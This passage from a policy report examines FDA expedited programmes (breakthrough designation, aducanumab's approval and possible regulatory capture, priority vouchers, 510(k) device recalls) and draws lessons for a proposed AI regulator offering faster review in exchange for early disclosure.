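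However, among breakthrough drugs with known dates, 71% received the designation after their first Phase III trial had begun, too late for the FDA to improve that trial's design before it started. The FDA could still have helped these companies finish sooner in other ways. When Chandra and colleagues left out the drugs designated after Phase III began, the estimated time saving rose to 52%, based on at most 23 breakthrough drugs. This suggests that earlier advice saves more time. But the drugs with the best early results may also get the designation earliest, and they would probably be developed fastest even without it.

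Stern (2024) estimated that breakthrough designation shortened the time from a company's meeting with regulators at the end of Phase II to the drug's approval by 30%. FDA experts chose the comparison drugs for that study. The two estimates aren't fully independent, because Stern and an FDA employee both worked on the earlier study.

The designation had no measurable effect on the length of the FDA's own review, so the time saved came before the application. The proposed AI exchange would shorten the review itself, and the breakthrough programme provides no evidence that this would be safe.

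### Side effects after approval

To measure safety, Chandra and colleagues divided the number of reports naming each drug as the main suspect in an adverse event by the number of prescriptions. Their main analysis showed no significant effect of the designation over periods of two to six months after approval. However, the 95% range at six months runs from 71% fewer reports per prescription to almost three times as many. In two alternative versions of the analysis, they found significantly more reports at four months.

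Six months is also a short time to look for harm. In Downing's study of new drugs, the first safety event typically came 4.2 years after approval. Chandra and colleagues also left out nine drugs that companies later discontinued, some of which may have been unsafe.

A study with longer follow-up offers some reassurance. *Postmarketing safety of orphan drugs* (Fan, Chan and colleagues, 2022) followed 214 drugs for rare diseases, including 53 with breakthrough designation, for a median of 6.7 years. Drugs meant for long-term use, and those with a boxed warning from the start, were more likely to have severe safety events. Breakthrough status was not a significant predictor. But only 31 of the drugs had a severe event, and the breakthrough drugs were among the newest, so the study could have missed a moderate effect.

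### Are breakthrough cancer drugs better?

Hwang and colleagues (2018) compared 25 breakthrough cancer drugs with 33 others approved between 2012 and 2017. The European Society for Medical Oncology (ESMO) summarized the results.

| Measure | Breakthrough drugs | Other drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to first approval | 5.2 years | 7.1 years |
| Median gain in progression-free survival | 8.6 months | 4.0 months |
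| Response rate in solid tumours | 37% | 39% |
| Serious adverse events | 38% | 36% |
| Deaths not attributed to the cancer getting worse | 6% | 4% |

Only the difference in time was statistically significant. The drugs may still differ in benefit, since a sample of 58 can easily miss a real difference, and breakthrough drugs delayed the disease for twice as long at the median. A larger study, *Breakthrough Therapy Cancer Drugs and Indications With FDA Approval* (Michaeli and Michaeli, 2024), examined 355 cancer indications and found a median survival gain of 4.8 months for breakthrough indications, compared with 3.2 months for the others. The survival comparison includes only indications with a randomised trial, which excludes about half of the breakthrough indications.

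The safety figures in Hwang's study come from trials before approval, so they can't show what happened once more patients took the drugs. *Longitudinal changes in the relative toxicity of FDA-approved oncology therapeutics* compares early trial reports with later updates and concludes that the early reports tend to underestimate how much more harmful a new drug is than the alternative. Similar safety records at approval are therefore weak evidence of similar safety later.

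### More label changes for expedited drugs

Mostaghim and colleagues (2017) used a different measure, the number of times a drug's safety label changed after approval. Of the 382 drugs they began with, 135 had come through an expedited programme. They could pair 96 of these with an ordinary drug of the same class approved within three years of it. The expedited drugs had 0.94 label changes a year, compared with 0.68 for the others, or about one extra change per drug every four years.

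Changes to boxed warnings and to statements about who must not take the drug, the most serious parts of the label, were 48% more frequent. *Speed vs safety in the FDA's new drug approvals* (Doshi, 2017) gives the range as 7% to 106%. Only 3 of the 67 changes to boxed warnings described a reduced risk.

Mostaghim's study and Chandra and colleagues' study appear to disagree because they compare different things. Mostaghim's expedited drugs came through accelerated approval, priority review or fast track. Chandra and colleagues controlled for those programmes and examined what breakthrough designation added. In their data, drugs with priority review had about two and a half times as many adverse-event reports per prescription at six months as drugs without it. Both studies therefore found more safety problems among expedited drugs, but neither shows that early contact caused them.

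Expedited drugs could also need more label changes for reasons other than speed:

- **Sicker patients:** Pairing drugs by class only partly corrects for how ill the patients are.
- **Newer drug classes:** Doctors know less about the side effects of a new kind of drug, so they have more to discover. The 39 expedited drugs without a match may have included some of the newest.
- **Closer watching:** Studies required after approval may have found more of these drugs' harms, as Mooghali and colleagues suggested for cancer drugs.

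A label change also shows that someone found a risk, but it doesn't show how many patients were hurt. Mostaghim's results are a good reason to keep monitoring expedited drugs, though we can't use them to estimate how much harm a faster route to approval causes.

### Where the saved time comes from

Early advice can save time by sparing a company a trial that the FDA would later reject. In that case the public loses nothing. But the FDA might instead agree to a smaller or simpler trial, which could leave it with less evidence even though the legal standard stayed the same.

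Breakthrough cancer drugs have smaller trials. Michaeli and Michaeli found a median of 149 patients in the trials behind their approvals, compared with 326 for other cancer drugs. They also found that 53% of breakthrough indications relied on trials with no comparison group, about twice the share of other indications.

A small trial can still be convincing if the drug works very well. Suppose 30% of patients respond to the existing treatment. By a standard calculation, a trial needs about 90 patients in each group to detect a rise to 50%, but only about 21 to detect a rise to 70%. A trial that small would still easily miss rare side effects, which is also a problem with accelerated approval.

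The small trials may have more to do with the type of drug than with the designation. Chandra and colleagues found no significant difference between designated drugs and similar earlier drugs in the number of patients, trial sites or treatment groups. But they found that the designation reduced the share of drugs with randomised Phase III trials by 16 percentage points, though this result was only marginally significant. It also reduced the share with double-blind trials, in which neither patients nor researchers know who is taking the new drug, by 45 points.

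Part of this difference may come from accelerated approval. Puthumana and colleagues (2018) studied the trials behind breakthrough approvals, and The Hospitalist's *For some approvals, the benefits are worth the risks* reports that 24 drugs without accelerated approval had randomised trials, compared with three that had it. For double-blind trials, the numbers were 20 and one. But Chandra and colleagues still found less blinding after adjusting for accelerated approval, so accelerated approval can't easily explain the whole difference.

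Simpler trials are sometimes reasonable. Janet Woodcock, then head of the FDA's drug centre, said that doctors generally wouldn't give a placebo to seriously ill cancer patients, according to The Scientist's *Questions Raised About “Breakthrough” Therapies’ Clinical Support*. Chandra and colleagues add that patients may be more willing to join a trial if they know they will get the new drug, so an open trial may collect more complete data. But patients and doctors who know who is taking the drug may judge its effects more favourably, which matters more when a trial measures pain than when it measures survival.

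The evidence is mixed on whether companies gain mainly from the FDA's expertise. From the start of Phase III, less experienced companies saved about 40% and experienced ones about 20%, which makes sense if less experienced companies have more to learn. But from the start of Phase II, experienced companies saved more (37%, compared with 25%). Kantor and Haga also found that small and medium-sized companies used the programme less. Of the new drugs from these companies, 8% had the designation, compared with 23% of those from large companies.

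No study separates the time saved by better planning from the time saved by simpler trials. Both probably contributed, and blinding became so much less common that we can't assume all the time was saved without making the trials less rigorous.

### Early advice on testing AI models

An AI regulator could copy this programme by offering early advice instead of a shorter review. Suppose a developer without advice has a 30% chance of choosing tests that the regulator later rejects, and would need 60 days to redo them. Agreeing the test plan in January would save it 18 days on average without removing any tests. In the earlier participation example, this would attract even the risky firm, which wanted to save more than ten days. The regulator would keep the full review and still get the information in the filing.

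The gain would probably be smaller than for drugs, because AI developers spend much less time on testing. Cutting 23% from a four-year Phase III trial would save nearly a year, but cutting 23% from 90 days of testing would save only three weeks.

An AI developer also has less evidence to show before training than a drug company has after its first trials. The regulator could accept an early filing but wait for results from a partly trained model before promising faster review. It could withdraw the promise if later results contradicted the filing, as the FDA can rescind a breakthrough designation.

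Keeping the rule unchanged would not be enough to preserve the evidence standard. The FDA's legal standard stayed the same while blinded trials became less common among breakthrough drugs. An AI regulator could guard against a similar change by setting minimum tests before it talks to any developer and publishing how the tests for early filers differ from those for everyone else. It could also give the final review to staff who didn't help design the tests, since they would find it easier to admit that a test was inadequate.

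The scheme's name also matters. Chandra and colleagues cite a survey in which doctors often overestimated how well a "breakthrough" drug works. Jonathan Darrow, who worked on Hwang's study, warned in STAT's *The latest look at FDA’s breakthrough designation finds no benefits from cancer meds* that the word may also help justify exceptionally high prices. AI developers would have a similar reason to advertise early disclosure as a sign of safety, so the regulator should forbid them to present it as an endorsement.

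## Aducanumab and the priority vouchers

Early contact with the FDA probably helps companies plan better trials, but reviewers may also spend months working with a company whose product they will later judge, and may come to want that product to succeed. Two FDA cases show how difficult it can be to tell cooperation from regulatory capture. Agency staff spent a year analysing data with Biogen, the maker of the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab (Aduhelm), and the agency approved the drug even though its outside advisers had rejected the evidence. With its priority vouchers, the FDA promised decisions within one or two months to companies it chose partly for reasons unrelated to a drug's safety.

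### How capture could happen

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, describe capture as regulation that repeatedly serves an industry instead of the public because the industry has worked to make it so. Capture seldom involves bribery. An official who spends a year trying to rescue a product has a stake in the result, since rejection would mean the year was wasted. In the same book, James Kwak describes "cultural capture", in which regulators adopt an industry's view of a problem because they deal with its people every day and respect them.

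Regulators also depend on companies for knowledge. Nolan McCarty argues in another chapter that capture is more likely when a subject is complex and the agency has few experts of its own. An AI regulator would be in that position, because the developer knows the model best and employs many of the people who could check its tests.

The FDA's reliance on company fees can also influence its decisions, as can any hopes its staff have of working in industry. Politicians can press an agency's leaders too, on behalf of a company or patients, or for their own purposes. Political pressure is industry capture only if a company is behind it, but a reviewer may find it just as hard to resist.

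Some apparent signs of capture have innocent explanations. In *Protection without Capture* (2004), Carpenter showed that an honest agency may favour established companies because it knows more about them. Frequent meetings are also weak evidence of capture, since the nuclear regulator rejected Oklo's application after more than three years of early contact. Carpenter therefore proposes a demanding test in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*. A critic should say what decision would have served the public, then show that the agency moved away from it towards the industry's interest and that the industry caused the move. In practice, it helps to ask whether new evidence explains the agency's change of mind and how the agency treated staff who disagreed.

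### Two trials with different results

Aducanumab removes amyloid, a protein that forms plaques in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. In 2015 Biogen began two identical Phase III trials to test whether the drug slowed mental decline. The company halted both in March 2019, after an independent committee calculated from the early results that neither was likely to succeed.

The fuller data were more confusing. *Two Randomized Phase 3 Studies of Aducanumab in Early Alzheimer's Disease* (Budd Haeberlein et al., 2022) reports that patients on the high dose in one trial declined 22% more slowly than patients on a placebo, a difference of 0.39 points on an 18-point scale. In the other trial, patients on the high dose did slightly worse than those on the placebo.

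A split result like this is weak evidence. A drug that does nothing has about a 2.5% chance of showing a significant benefit in a single trial. If it is tested in two trials, it has about a 1 in 1,600 chance of succeeding in both, but about a 5% chance of succeeding in at least one. Researchers who already know which trial succeeded can often find a reason to trust it more. Biogen argued that too few patients in the failed trial had taken the full dose for long enough. That may be true, but the company proposed this explanation after seeing the results.

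### A year of joint work

In May 2019 Biogen's head of research, Alfred Sandrock, met Billy Dunn, who ran the FDA's neuroscience office, at a conference in Philadelphia. Sandrock told him about findings from the halted trials, and Dunn suggested a formal meeting. At that meeting, on 14 June, the FDA and Biogen agreed to analyse the data in a joint working group.

*The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022), by the House Committee on Oversight and Reform and the Committee on Energy and Commerce, is the fullest account of what followed. It is based on an 18-month investigation. Democrats led the investigation and Republicans did not contribute, according to a Wall Street Journal article quoted in Discoveries in Health Policy's *House Releases 47-page Report on Adulhelm Approval Process* (2022). But much of the account comes from FDA and Biogen documents, including a previously unpublished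 internal FDA review.

The investigators counted at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges between July 2019 and July 2020, or more than two a week. The FDA had no official record of at least 66 of the calls and emails. According to one FDA reviewer, Biogen kept the records of the working group's meetings and emailed them to the agency. HHS OIG, the health department's inspector general, later found records of only five meetings from that year in the drug's official file.

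FDA guidance encourages regular contact with companies. The agency's internal review, finished a week before the approval, found that the collaboration "exceeded the norm in some respects" but was appropriate. Patients badly needed a treatment, and Dunn had thought the successful trial might be "a home run". But the House committees point out that the FDA agreed to the joint work before anyone had done the analysis that could support such optimism.

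The FDA's statisticians were less hopeful. In September 2019 their reviewer told colleagues that the data did not provide substantial evidence that the drug worked. The statisticians had taken part in the working group, but from about October, after they had raised concerns, they were no longer invited. This is stronger evidence of a problem than the number of meetings, because a group trying to find out whether the drug worked needed to hear from people who doubted it.

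### The advisers' vote and the change of course

Before an advisory committee meets, the FDA and the company normally prepare separate briefing documents. For aducanumab, they wrote one together. Only the FDA's cancer office had done this before, in nine cases where its reviewers broadly agreed. Biogen saw the FDA's responses in draft, and the agency asked the company to take a paragraph that FDA staff had written and move it into Biogen's section. The statisticians received the draft two or three days before their comments were due. The FDA's internal review later concluded that a joint document was inappropriate when the agency's offices disagreed so much.

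The committee of outside experts was still not persuaded. HHS OIG gives its votes of 6 November 2020:

| Question | Yes | No | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the successful trial, viewed alone, give strong evidence that the drug works? | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Does an earlier, smaller trial support that conclusion? | 0 | 7 | 4 |
| Is there strong evidence that the drug affects amyloid plaques? | 5 | 0 | 6 |
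| Considering all the data, can the successful trial serve as the main evidence that the drug works? | 0 | 10 | 1 |

The FDA continued to consider regular approval until 7 April 2021, when an internal council of experts also responded unfavourably. Three weeks later, the FDA told Biogen that it was considering accelerated approval, with the reduction in amyloid as the surrogate endpoint. Dunn had told the advisory committee in November that the FDA was not using amyloid in this way. In its 2018 guidance, the agency had said there was no sufficiently reliable evidence that such a change would be reasonably likely to predict a benefit.

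Neither the advisory committee nor the internal council had considered accelerated approval, and the FDA did not consult them again. The head of biostatistics opposed any approval, but the leaders of the FDA's drug, biologics and cancer centres all supported it, so the decision didn't rest only on the people who had worked most closely with Biogen. The FDA approved the drug on 7 June 2021. Three members of the advisory committee resigned in protest, and one called it "probably the worst drug approval decision in recent U.S. history".

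The approval covered everyone with Alzheimer's disease, although the trials had enrolled only people with mild cognitive impairment or mild dementia. The FDA had suggested this broad wording to Biogen a year earlier. Some Biogen staff worried that the company lacked safety data for sicker patients and could lose credibility, but Biogen accepted the wording. After a month of criticism, it asked the FDA to clarify which patients should start treatment. The FDA went further than some people at Biogen thought wise, which suggests that its officials had come to believe in the drug and were not just giving in to company pressure, as they would in a simple case of capture.

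### How the FDA defended the approval

In *Approval of Aducanumab for Alzheimer Disease*, Dunn, Stein and Cavazzoni (2021) defended the FDA's approval of the drug soon after it was announced. They began with the severity of the disease and patients' two-decade wait for a new drug. When the FDA announced the approval, Patrizia Cavazzoni, who led its drug centre, said the data supported letting patients and their caregivers choose, according to RAPS.

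The FDA also gave scientific reasons. In one of the halted trials, larger reductions in amyloid were associated with better results for patients, and data from two similar drugs, lecanemab and donanemab, supported the same link. The agency told the House committees that some of these data weren't available when the advisers met. That is at least partly right, since the donanemab results came out later, in early 2021. New evidence may therefore explain part of the FDA's change of mind, but it would also have been a good reason to consult the advisers again.

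Later results made amyloid look like a better surrogate than many critics had expected. The FDA gave lecanemab regular approval in 2023, after a confirmatory trial showed a benefit, and did the same for donanemab in 2024. But Roche's gantenerumab, another drug that targets amyloid, failed in two trials in 2022. None of these trials could establish whether aducanumab worked. The FDA had given Biogen until August 2029 to complete a confirmatory trial, but in 2024 the company announced that it would end the trial and stop selling the drug.

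Patients also took a risk. *Amyloid-Related Imaging Abnormalities in 2 Phase 3 Studies Evaluating Aducanumab in Patients With Early Alzheimer Disease* (Salloway et al., 2022) reported brain swelling on the scans of about 35% of patients on the high dose, though most of them had no symptoms. Few people took the drug after approval. Biogen first charged $56,000 a year, several hospitals and insurers refused to use or pay for it, and in 2022 Medicare limited coverage to patients in approved studies. Buyers therefore prevented much of the harm that a bad approval could have done. They would be less likely to prevent harm from an AI model, because a model that is dangerous if misused may still be very useful to its customers.

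According to Good Morning America, the FDA told ABC News that it had based its decision on a scientific evaluation of the data and had begun making changes in line with the investigators' recommendations.

### Was it capture?

The inspector general's review of 24 accelerated approvals helps show how unusual the case was. The inspector general raised similar concerns about only two other drugs, Makena and Exondys 51, even though staff had chosen 10 of the 24 approvals because interviewees had found them worrying. BioCentury's *HHS OIG highlights flaws in three accelerated approvals* (2025) notes that the review found no malfeasance or systemic failure. But the inspector general did not judge whether the decisions themselves were right.

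Poor records were more common. Of 152 meetings about the 24 drugs, 24% had no minutes or summary of their own. The FDA says it has since updated its procedures, and HHS OIG recorded its recommendation on record-keeping as implemented in May 2026.

The approval of Exondys 51, the muscle disease drug, is a clearer example of a regulator adopting a company's interests. The head of the FDA's drug centre argued for approval partly because the company might otherwise lack the money to continue its research. The director of the office that led the review formally disputed the decision, but the Commissioner upheld the approval. A single lenient decision can also lower the evidence standard for later products. Between 2019 and 2021, the FDA approved three more drugs for the disease on the same surrogate endpoint. A reviewer of one of them doubted that the evidence met the standard but felt bound by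 the earlier approvals.

Aducanumab meets part of Carpenter's test for capture. Biogen deliberately sought close contact with the FDA, which one internal document called a "high-touch engagement strategy", and the agency moved towards the company's position despite unfavourable advice. It is much harder to show that Biogen caused the move, because the disease was fatal, patients wanted the drug and some of the data were encouraging, all of which could also have swayed officials. The case is good evidence that close collaboration can weaken a review, but only suggestive evidence of capture in the strict sense.

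### Vouchers for a two-month review

In June 2025 the FDA, then led by Marty Makary, announced the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher. A company with a voucher could expect a decision within one or two months of filing a complete application, instead of the usual 10 to 12 months. Each voucher covers one application, and the company can't sell it.

Under the programme, a company hands over some information early and gets a shorter review, which is a version of the proposed exchange. In its June 2025 announcement, the FDA asked for the manufacturing section and a draft label at least 60 days before the final application. The company also has extra contact with FDA staff, who can start reading parts of the application as they arrive.

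The detection formula used earlier gives a rough idea of how useful those documents would have to be. Cutting a 180-day priority review to 45 days removes 135 days. If the FDA gets 60 days' notice in return, ρ must be 135/60, or 2.25, for the FDA to break even. Each day of notice would have to be worth more than two days of ordinary review, but a manufacturing file and a draft label can't show whether the drug works. The FDA might still review the drug properly if applications normally spend much of the review period waiting, or if more people work on it at once. But reviewers who drop other work for a voucher drug may delay the drugs of companies without vouchers.

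Peter Stein, a former head of the FDA's Office of New Drugs, said the timeline was almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers", according to RAPS. Stein was not opposed to flexibility, since he had helped write the FDA's defence of the aducanumab approval.

The FDA answers that the standards have not changed. According to its *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program*, the usual review team makes its own recommendation and then discusses it with a council of senior officials. The format imitates a hospital "tumour board", where different specialists discuss a patient. The centre responsible for the product makes the final decision.

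Some reviews were as fast as promised. When it announced a public hearing in 2026, the FDA reported approving two cancer drugs 44 and 55 days after filing. The programme saved eight months or more for several drugs, according to McGovern (2026) in *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program*. But the agency already knew some of the products, such as the weight-loss drug Wegovy, reviewed at a higher dose, and an existing sickle cell treatment, reviewed for use in younger children. Hurrying such reviews is safer than hurrying the review of an entirely new drug, so we may not learn much about harder cases from their speed.

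It is too early to judge the safety of the approved drugs. The first voucher approval came on 9 December 2025, and safety problems with new drugs usually take years to appear.

### How the FDA chose the drugs

To qualify, a product must serve at least one of five national priorities: a public health crisis, an innovative treatment, a large unmet medical need, domestic manufacturing or affordability. The last two can depend on what the company agrees to do rather than on how promising its drug is. HHS's announcement of the first nine vouchers, *FDA Awards First-Ever National Priority Vouchers to Nine Sponsors* (2025), mentioned "Most Favored Nation" pricing, a policy that ties American prices to lower prices abroad. When the FDA announced the second group, it said that some of the companies had agreed to make their products more affordable or move manufacturing to the United States.

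The advocacy group CSPI (2026) found that 10 of the 22 voucher drugs came from companies that had made pricing deals with the White House. That number alone doesn't prove favouritism, because we would need to know how many unsuccessful applicants had such deals. Affordability was also an official criterion, so a pricing deal could count openly in a company's favour.

The larger problem is that the FDA was offering faster review in return for lower prices. Lower prices benefit the public, but they give reviewers no reason to expect that a drug needs less scrutiny. Early disclosure could at least help reviewers prepare. Once an agency treats faster review as a reward, its political leaders may start offering it in return for other things they want.

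The vouchers for psychedelic drugs show how quickly political priorities could affect the awards. On 18 April 2026 President Trump ordered the FDA to give vouchers to psychedelic drugs that had breakthrough designation and met the programme's criteria. Six days later, the agency announced three vouchers for companies developing psilocybin for two forms of depression and methylone for post-traumatic stress disorder. The drugs may well have qualified, but six days left little time for an independent selection. None had approval by November.

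CSPI also notes that senior officials help choose the drugs and also discuss their approval, and that many of these officials report directly to the Commissioner. The product centre may formally make the final decision, but its staff must first discuss the drug with people who have power over their careers and may already have chosen it for special treatment.

BioSpace's *9 Months In, FDA's New Priority Voucher Program Still Clouded With Uncertainty* reports that Democratic representative Jake Auchincloss called the programme "shrouded in secrecy". Companies struggled to work out how to qualify, and RAPS's *Industry groups press FDA for transparency, next steps for CNPV program* describes the industry's own requests for more openness. Other experts told BioSpace that the FDA should pause or cancel the programme, partly because of possible interference by its leaders. Makary defended the vouchers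 as a "game changer" for patients waiting for treatment. The FDA heard criticism and suggestions for improvement at a public hearing in June 2026, according to RAPS's *Stakeholders offer suggestions for improving FDA's CNPV program*.

### After Makary left

Makary left the FDA in May 2026, and the agency has awarded no vouchers since. In November Reuters reported that the agency had shelved the programme. The health department denies this and says it is using feedback from the hearing to refine the pilot. McGovern, summarising the Reuters report, counts 12 approvals, five since Makary left. The two most recent were a cholesterol pill and a drug for pancreatic cancer, and neither went before the council of senior officials. Career scientists again control the timetable for the nine drugs still in the programme.

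The pancreatic cancer drug reached approval about as quickly as breakthrough cancer drugs usually do. So the FDA could move fast on at least some important drugs without a special council.

With the programme in decline, a company that had planned its launch around a two-month review can no longer be sure of getting one. An AI developer that filed in January would likewise have to trust the regulator to keep its promise of faster approval in July. The developer would have less reason to trust that promise if it depended on one official, and the FDA still has no permanent commissioner. The White House withdrew its nominee, Heidi Overton, in November (Gardner, 2026, *White House pulls nomination for FDA nominee Overton*).

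Liu (2026), in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*, reports that the FDA also seems to have stopped publishing the letters in which it turns drugs down. Without those letters, outsiders will find it harder to check whether favoured companies get gentler treatment.

### Fees and later employment

If capture is common at the FDA, it should show up in more than a few controversial cases. Critics often point to the agency's funding. Demasi (2022) reports in *From FDA to MHRA* that company fees pay for about 65% of the FDA's work on drugs, compared with 89% of the European Medicines Agency's budget.

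These shares show that regulators depend on industry money, but not that the money changes their decisions. The European agency relies more on fees than the FDA does, yet in December 2021 its expert committee recommended against approving aducanumab. The FDA also collects an application fee whether or not it approves the drug, so it gains no immediate income by approving it.

The fees may have more influence through the laws that renew them, because the FDA negotiates the terms with the industry each time. Mitchell, Trivedi and Bach (2022), in *The Prescription Drug User Fee Act*, argue that these laws have also brought wider changes that suit drug companies. For example, Congress created breakthrough designation in the 2012 renewal. The industry could plausibly influence policy this way, although patients' groups also wanted faster access to drugs, and a change that helps companies can help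 patients too.

Evidence on later employment is also suggestive. *Future Jobs of FDA's Haematology-Oncology Reviewers* (Bien and Prasad, 2016) found that 15 of 26 cancer-drug reviewers who had left the agency went on to work for or advise drug companies. *FDA's Revolving Door* (Piller, 2018) looked at 16 medical examiners who had worked on 28 approvals and then left, and found that 11 were working for or advising companies they had recently regulated. Two of the officials who defended aducanumab also took industry roles later, though neither joined a company that made it. Dunn joined the board of Prothena, which develops Alzheimer's drugs, and Cavazzoni became chief medical officer of Pfizer.

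The samples are small, and a doctor who specialises in judging cancer drugs has few other places to use that skill. A better test is whether officials were kinder to their future employers before they left. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) found that American patent examiners granted more patents to the companies that later hired them. But in *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes*, deHaan, Kedia and colleagues (2015) found that SEC lawyers who left for private law firms had generally been tougher, perhaps to show off their skill. The FDA studies didn't compare reviewers' decisions in this way, so they show that reviewers have an incentive to favour companies, but not whether it affects their decisions.

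Pham-Kanter's *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (2014) provides more direct evidence, from the votes of 1,379 of the FDA's outside advisers between 1997 and 2011. Advisers with financial ties only to the company under review had about 1.5 times the odds of voting for its product as advisers with no ties. Those who also had ties to its competitors showed no such bias. Loyalty to one company seems to matter more than general contact with the industry. If so, an AI regulator should worry about a small team that works with the same developer for years, and it could move reviewers between companies.

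### Which safeguards were missing

The FDA lacked complete records on aducanumab, and its statisticians lost their place in the working group. Better minutes would have helped investigators but probably wouldn't have changed the decision. Keeping the statisticians involved might have helped more, because Biogen and the neuroscience office would have had to answer their objections during the analysis. Even so, senior officials knew about the dissent and overruled it.

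Another vote by the advisory committee would have been the most useful check. Its members had already resisted a favourable briefing, but the FDA controlled which questions they answered. The inspector general later recommended that the FDA's council on accelerated approval also review an application when reviewers disagree, advisers object or unplanned analyses are used. Aducanumab would have met all three conditions. The FDA replied that these reviews would waste the time of senior staff from other centres and might disqualify them from hearing later appeals. It was willing to have the leaders of the responsible centre advise instead, but those leaders had supported aducanumab's approval.

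Outsiders to the voucher programme also couldn't tell how the FDA chose among eligible drugs, and senior officials were involved in both the selection and the approval. A lottery among qualified applicants, or the same deadline for all of them, would have made favouritism harder. The FDA could also have required the review team to file its recommendation before meeting the council, and published any later change to it. Two months would still be too short for a difficult drug, so reviewers would also need the power to extend the deadline without the Commissioner's permission.

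An AI regulator could adopt most of these rules before it accepted its first early filing. It could log every contact with the developer, keep at least one sceptical reviewer in all joint work, and leave the final decision to people who took no part in that work. Publishing dissent would be harder because American reviews of frontier models are largely secret, but the regulator could give dissenting opinions to an outside body with the right to read the whole file.

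## Medical devices and software with lighter review

The FDA requires much less evidence from most makers of medical devices than from drug companies. A device can be anything from a bandage to a pacemaker, and many new ones go on sale without any test on patients. The device rules therefore show what can happen when a regulator accepts weaker evidence for a large class of products. They also cover software, including AI, which is the nearest medical equivalent to a frontier model.

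### Full approval and the 510(k) route

The maker of a high-risk device, such as a heart valve, normally needs premarket approval from the FDA, which requires clinical evidence that the device is safe and works. The FDA allows 180 days for the review but usually takes longer, according to *Recall Rates of Total Knee Arthroplasty Devices*. Makers of moderate-risk devices mostly use a route called 510(k). They must show that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, known as the predicate, and they often don't need a clinical trial. A third route, De Novo, is for moderate-risk devices that have no predicate.

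If a device turns out to have a fault, the maker usually starts a recall voluntarily. A recall can mean removing the device or correcting it where it is, for instance with new software. In a Class I recall, the fault has a reasonable chance of causing serious harm or death. A Class II recall generally involves temporary or reversible harm.

*Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) found that devices with the lighter review, known as 510(k), had a lower risk of recall than those with premarket approval. The study covered devices that entered the market between 2008 and 2017. It estimated that makers recall 12.6% of 510(k) devices within nine years, compared with 32.0% of devices with premarket approval. For Class I recalls, the figures were 0.9% and 5.8%.

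The FDA reserves full review for products whose failure can kill, such as heart implants. This selection effect, rather than the review itself, almost certainly explains why those devices are more dangerous. An AI regulator that gave lighter review only to weaker models would probably see few incidents among them too, and could wrongly conclude that lighter review was safe for all models. Comparisons between devices within the 510(k) route, or between similar devices under different rules, are more useful.

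### Devices based on faulty predecessors

The 510(k) route is based on the assumption that a device is safe enough if it closely resembles one that people already use. This assumption fails if the older device, called the predicate, has a fault, yet the rules let makers cite a predicate that is under a Class I recall.

*Association Between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices* (Everhart et al., 2023) used a text-reading program to identify the predicates of 35,176 devices that the FDA cleared between 2003 and 2018. By the end of 2020, makers had begun Class I or II recalls of 4,007 of these devices (11.4%). About 280 devices cited three or more predicates with ongoing recalls. Their chance of a recall was 9.3 percentage points higher than that of devices whose predicates had none (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 15.8), a difference nearly as large as the overall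 recall rate.

Devices also had slightly fewer recalls if even their newest predicate was fairly old, perhaps because people have had more time to find faults in an older product. This is a problem for frontier AI, because a developer that compares a new model with its last one may be relying on a model that has been in use for only a few months.

Kadakia and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations*, looked only at Class I recalls. They identified 156 devices with such a recall between 2017 and 2021, and found the predicates of 127. Of those 127, 56 (44%) had a predicate with its own Class I recall. Newer devices based on recalled ones were 6.4 times as likely to have a Class I recall as devices based on similar predicates without such a recall (95% confidence interval 3.6 to 11.4).

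The FDA responded that there had been fewer than 150 of these recalls in five years, while more than 120,000 devices had gone through the route, according to the National Center for Health Research's *An FDA pathway to clear medical devices puts patients at risk*. The absolute risk is fairly low. With the nine-year figure of 0.9% as a rough baseline, 6.4 times the risk is only about 6%. But reviewers can easily check whether a predicate is under recall, so they could prevent some of the harm.

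Neither study proves that makers copied the faults, because some kinds of device are more dangerous whoever makes them, and the researchers could only partly correct for this. Medical Xpress' *Certain 510(k) medical device characteristics are associated with recalls* (2023) reports that Karaca-Mandic, who worked on Everhart's study, still defends the 510(k) route as good for innovation and competition, but wants more guidance on the features linked to recalls. An AI regulator using a similar route could sensibly check the older model's incident record before accepting that a similar new one needs less testing, and ask the developer how it had fixed any faults.

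### Devices approved first in Europe

European rules used to let companies sell a device if it performed "as intended" and was likely to be safe, according to Medical Xpress' *Medical device regulation in the EU and US needs urgent reform* (2016). US regulators generally also wanted evidence that a high-risk device helped patients. Many companies therefore started in Europe.

Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues (2016), in *Comparison of Rates of Safety Issues and Reporting of Trial Outcomes*, followed 309 new heart, orthopaedic and neurological devices approved in Europe between 2005 and 2010. Safety alerts or recalls later affected 62 (27%) of the 232 devices approved first in Europe and 11 (14%) of the 77 approved first in the United States. After adjusting for device type, company size and other factors, the researchers estimated that the rate of alerts and recalls was 2.9 times as high for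 the Europe-first group (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 6.2).

This comparison is a better test of the evidence standard than comparing heart valves with bandages. However, companies chose where to apply first, and those with thin evidence had a good reason to choose Europe, so weaker products may explain some of the difference. That would still concern a regulator considering an easier route, since it should expect companies with thin evidence to choose that route too.

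Doctors also had trouble checking the evidence for themselves. Companies had published the main trial results for only 37 of the 75 devices (49%) that Hwang and colleagues classed as major innovations.

Europe later tightened its rules, but may now loosen them. *How to Make Medical Device Registry Data Fit for Purpose* reports that proposed changes would let makers of high-risk devices rely more on data from similar products, and that some new implants could go on sale without clinical evidence of their own. The proposal would also accept more non-clinical evidence, such as computer simulation. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications* welcomes such evidence for some AI devices, which ordinary clinical trials may not suit, but questions whether it would protect patients from the riskier ones.

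### Early contact for breakthrough devices

The FDA's Breakthrough Devices Program resembles breakthrough therapy designation for drugs. A maker can apply any time before it seeks permission to sell the device, and the FDA decides within 60 days. The device must show potential to treat or diagnose a life-threatening or irreversibly debilitating condition more effectively, and meet one further test, such as having no approved alternative.

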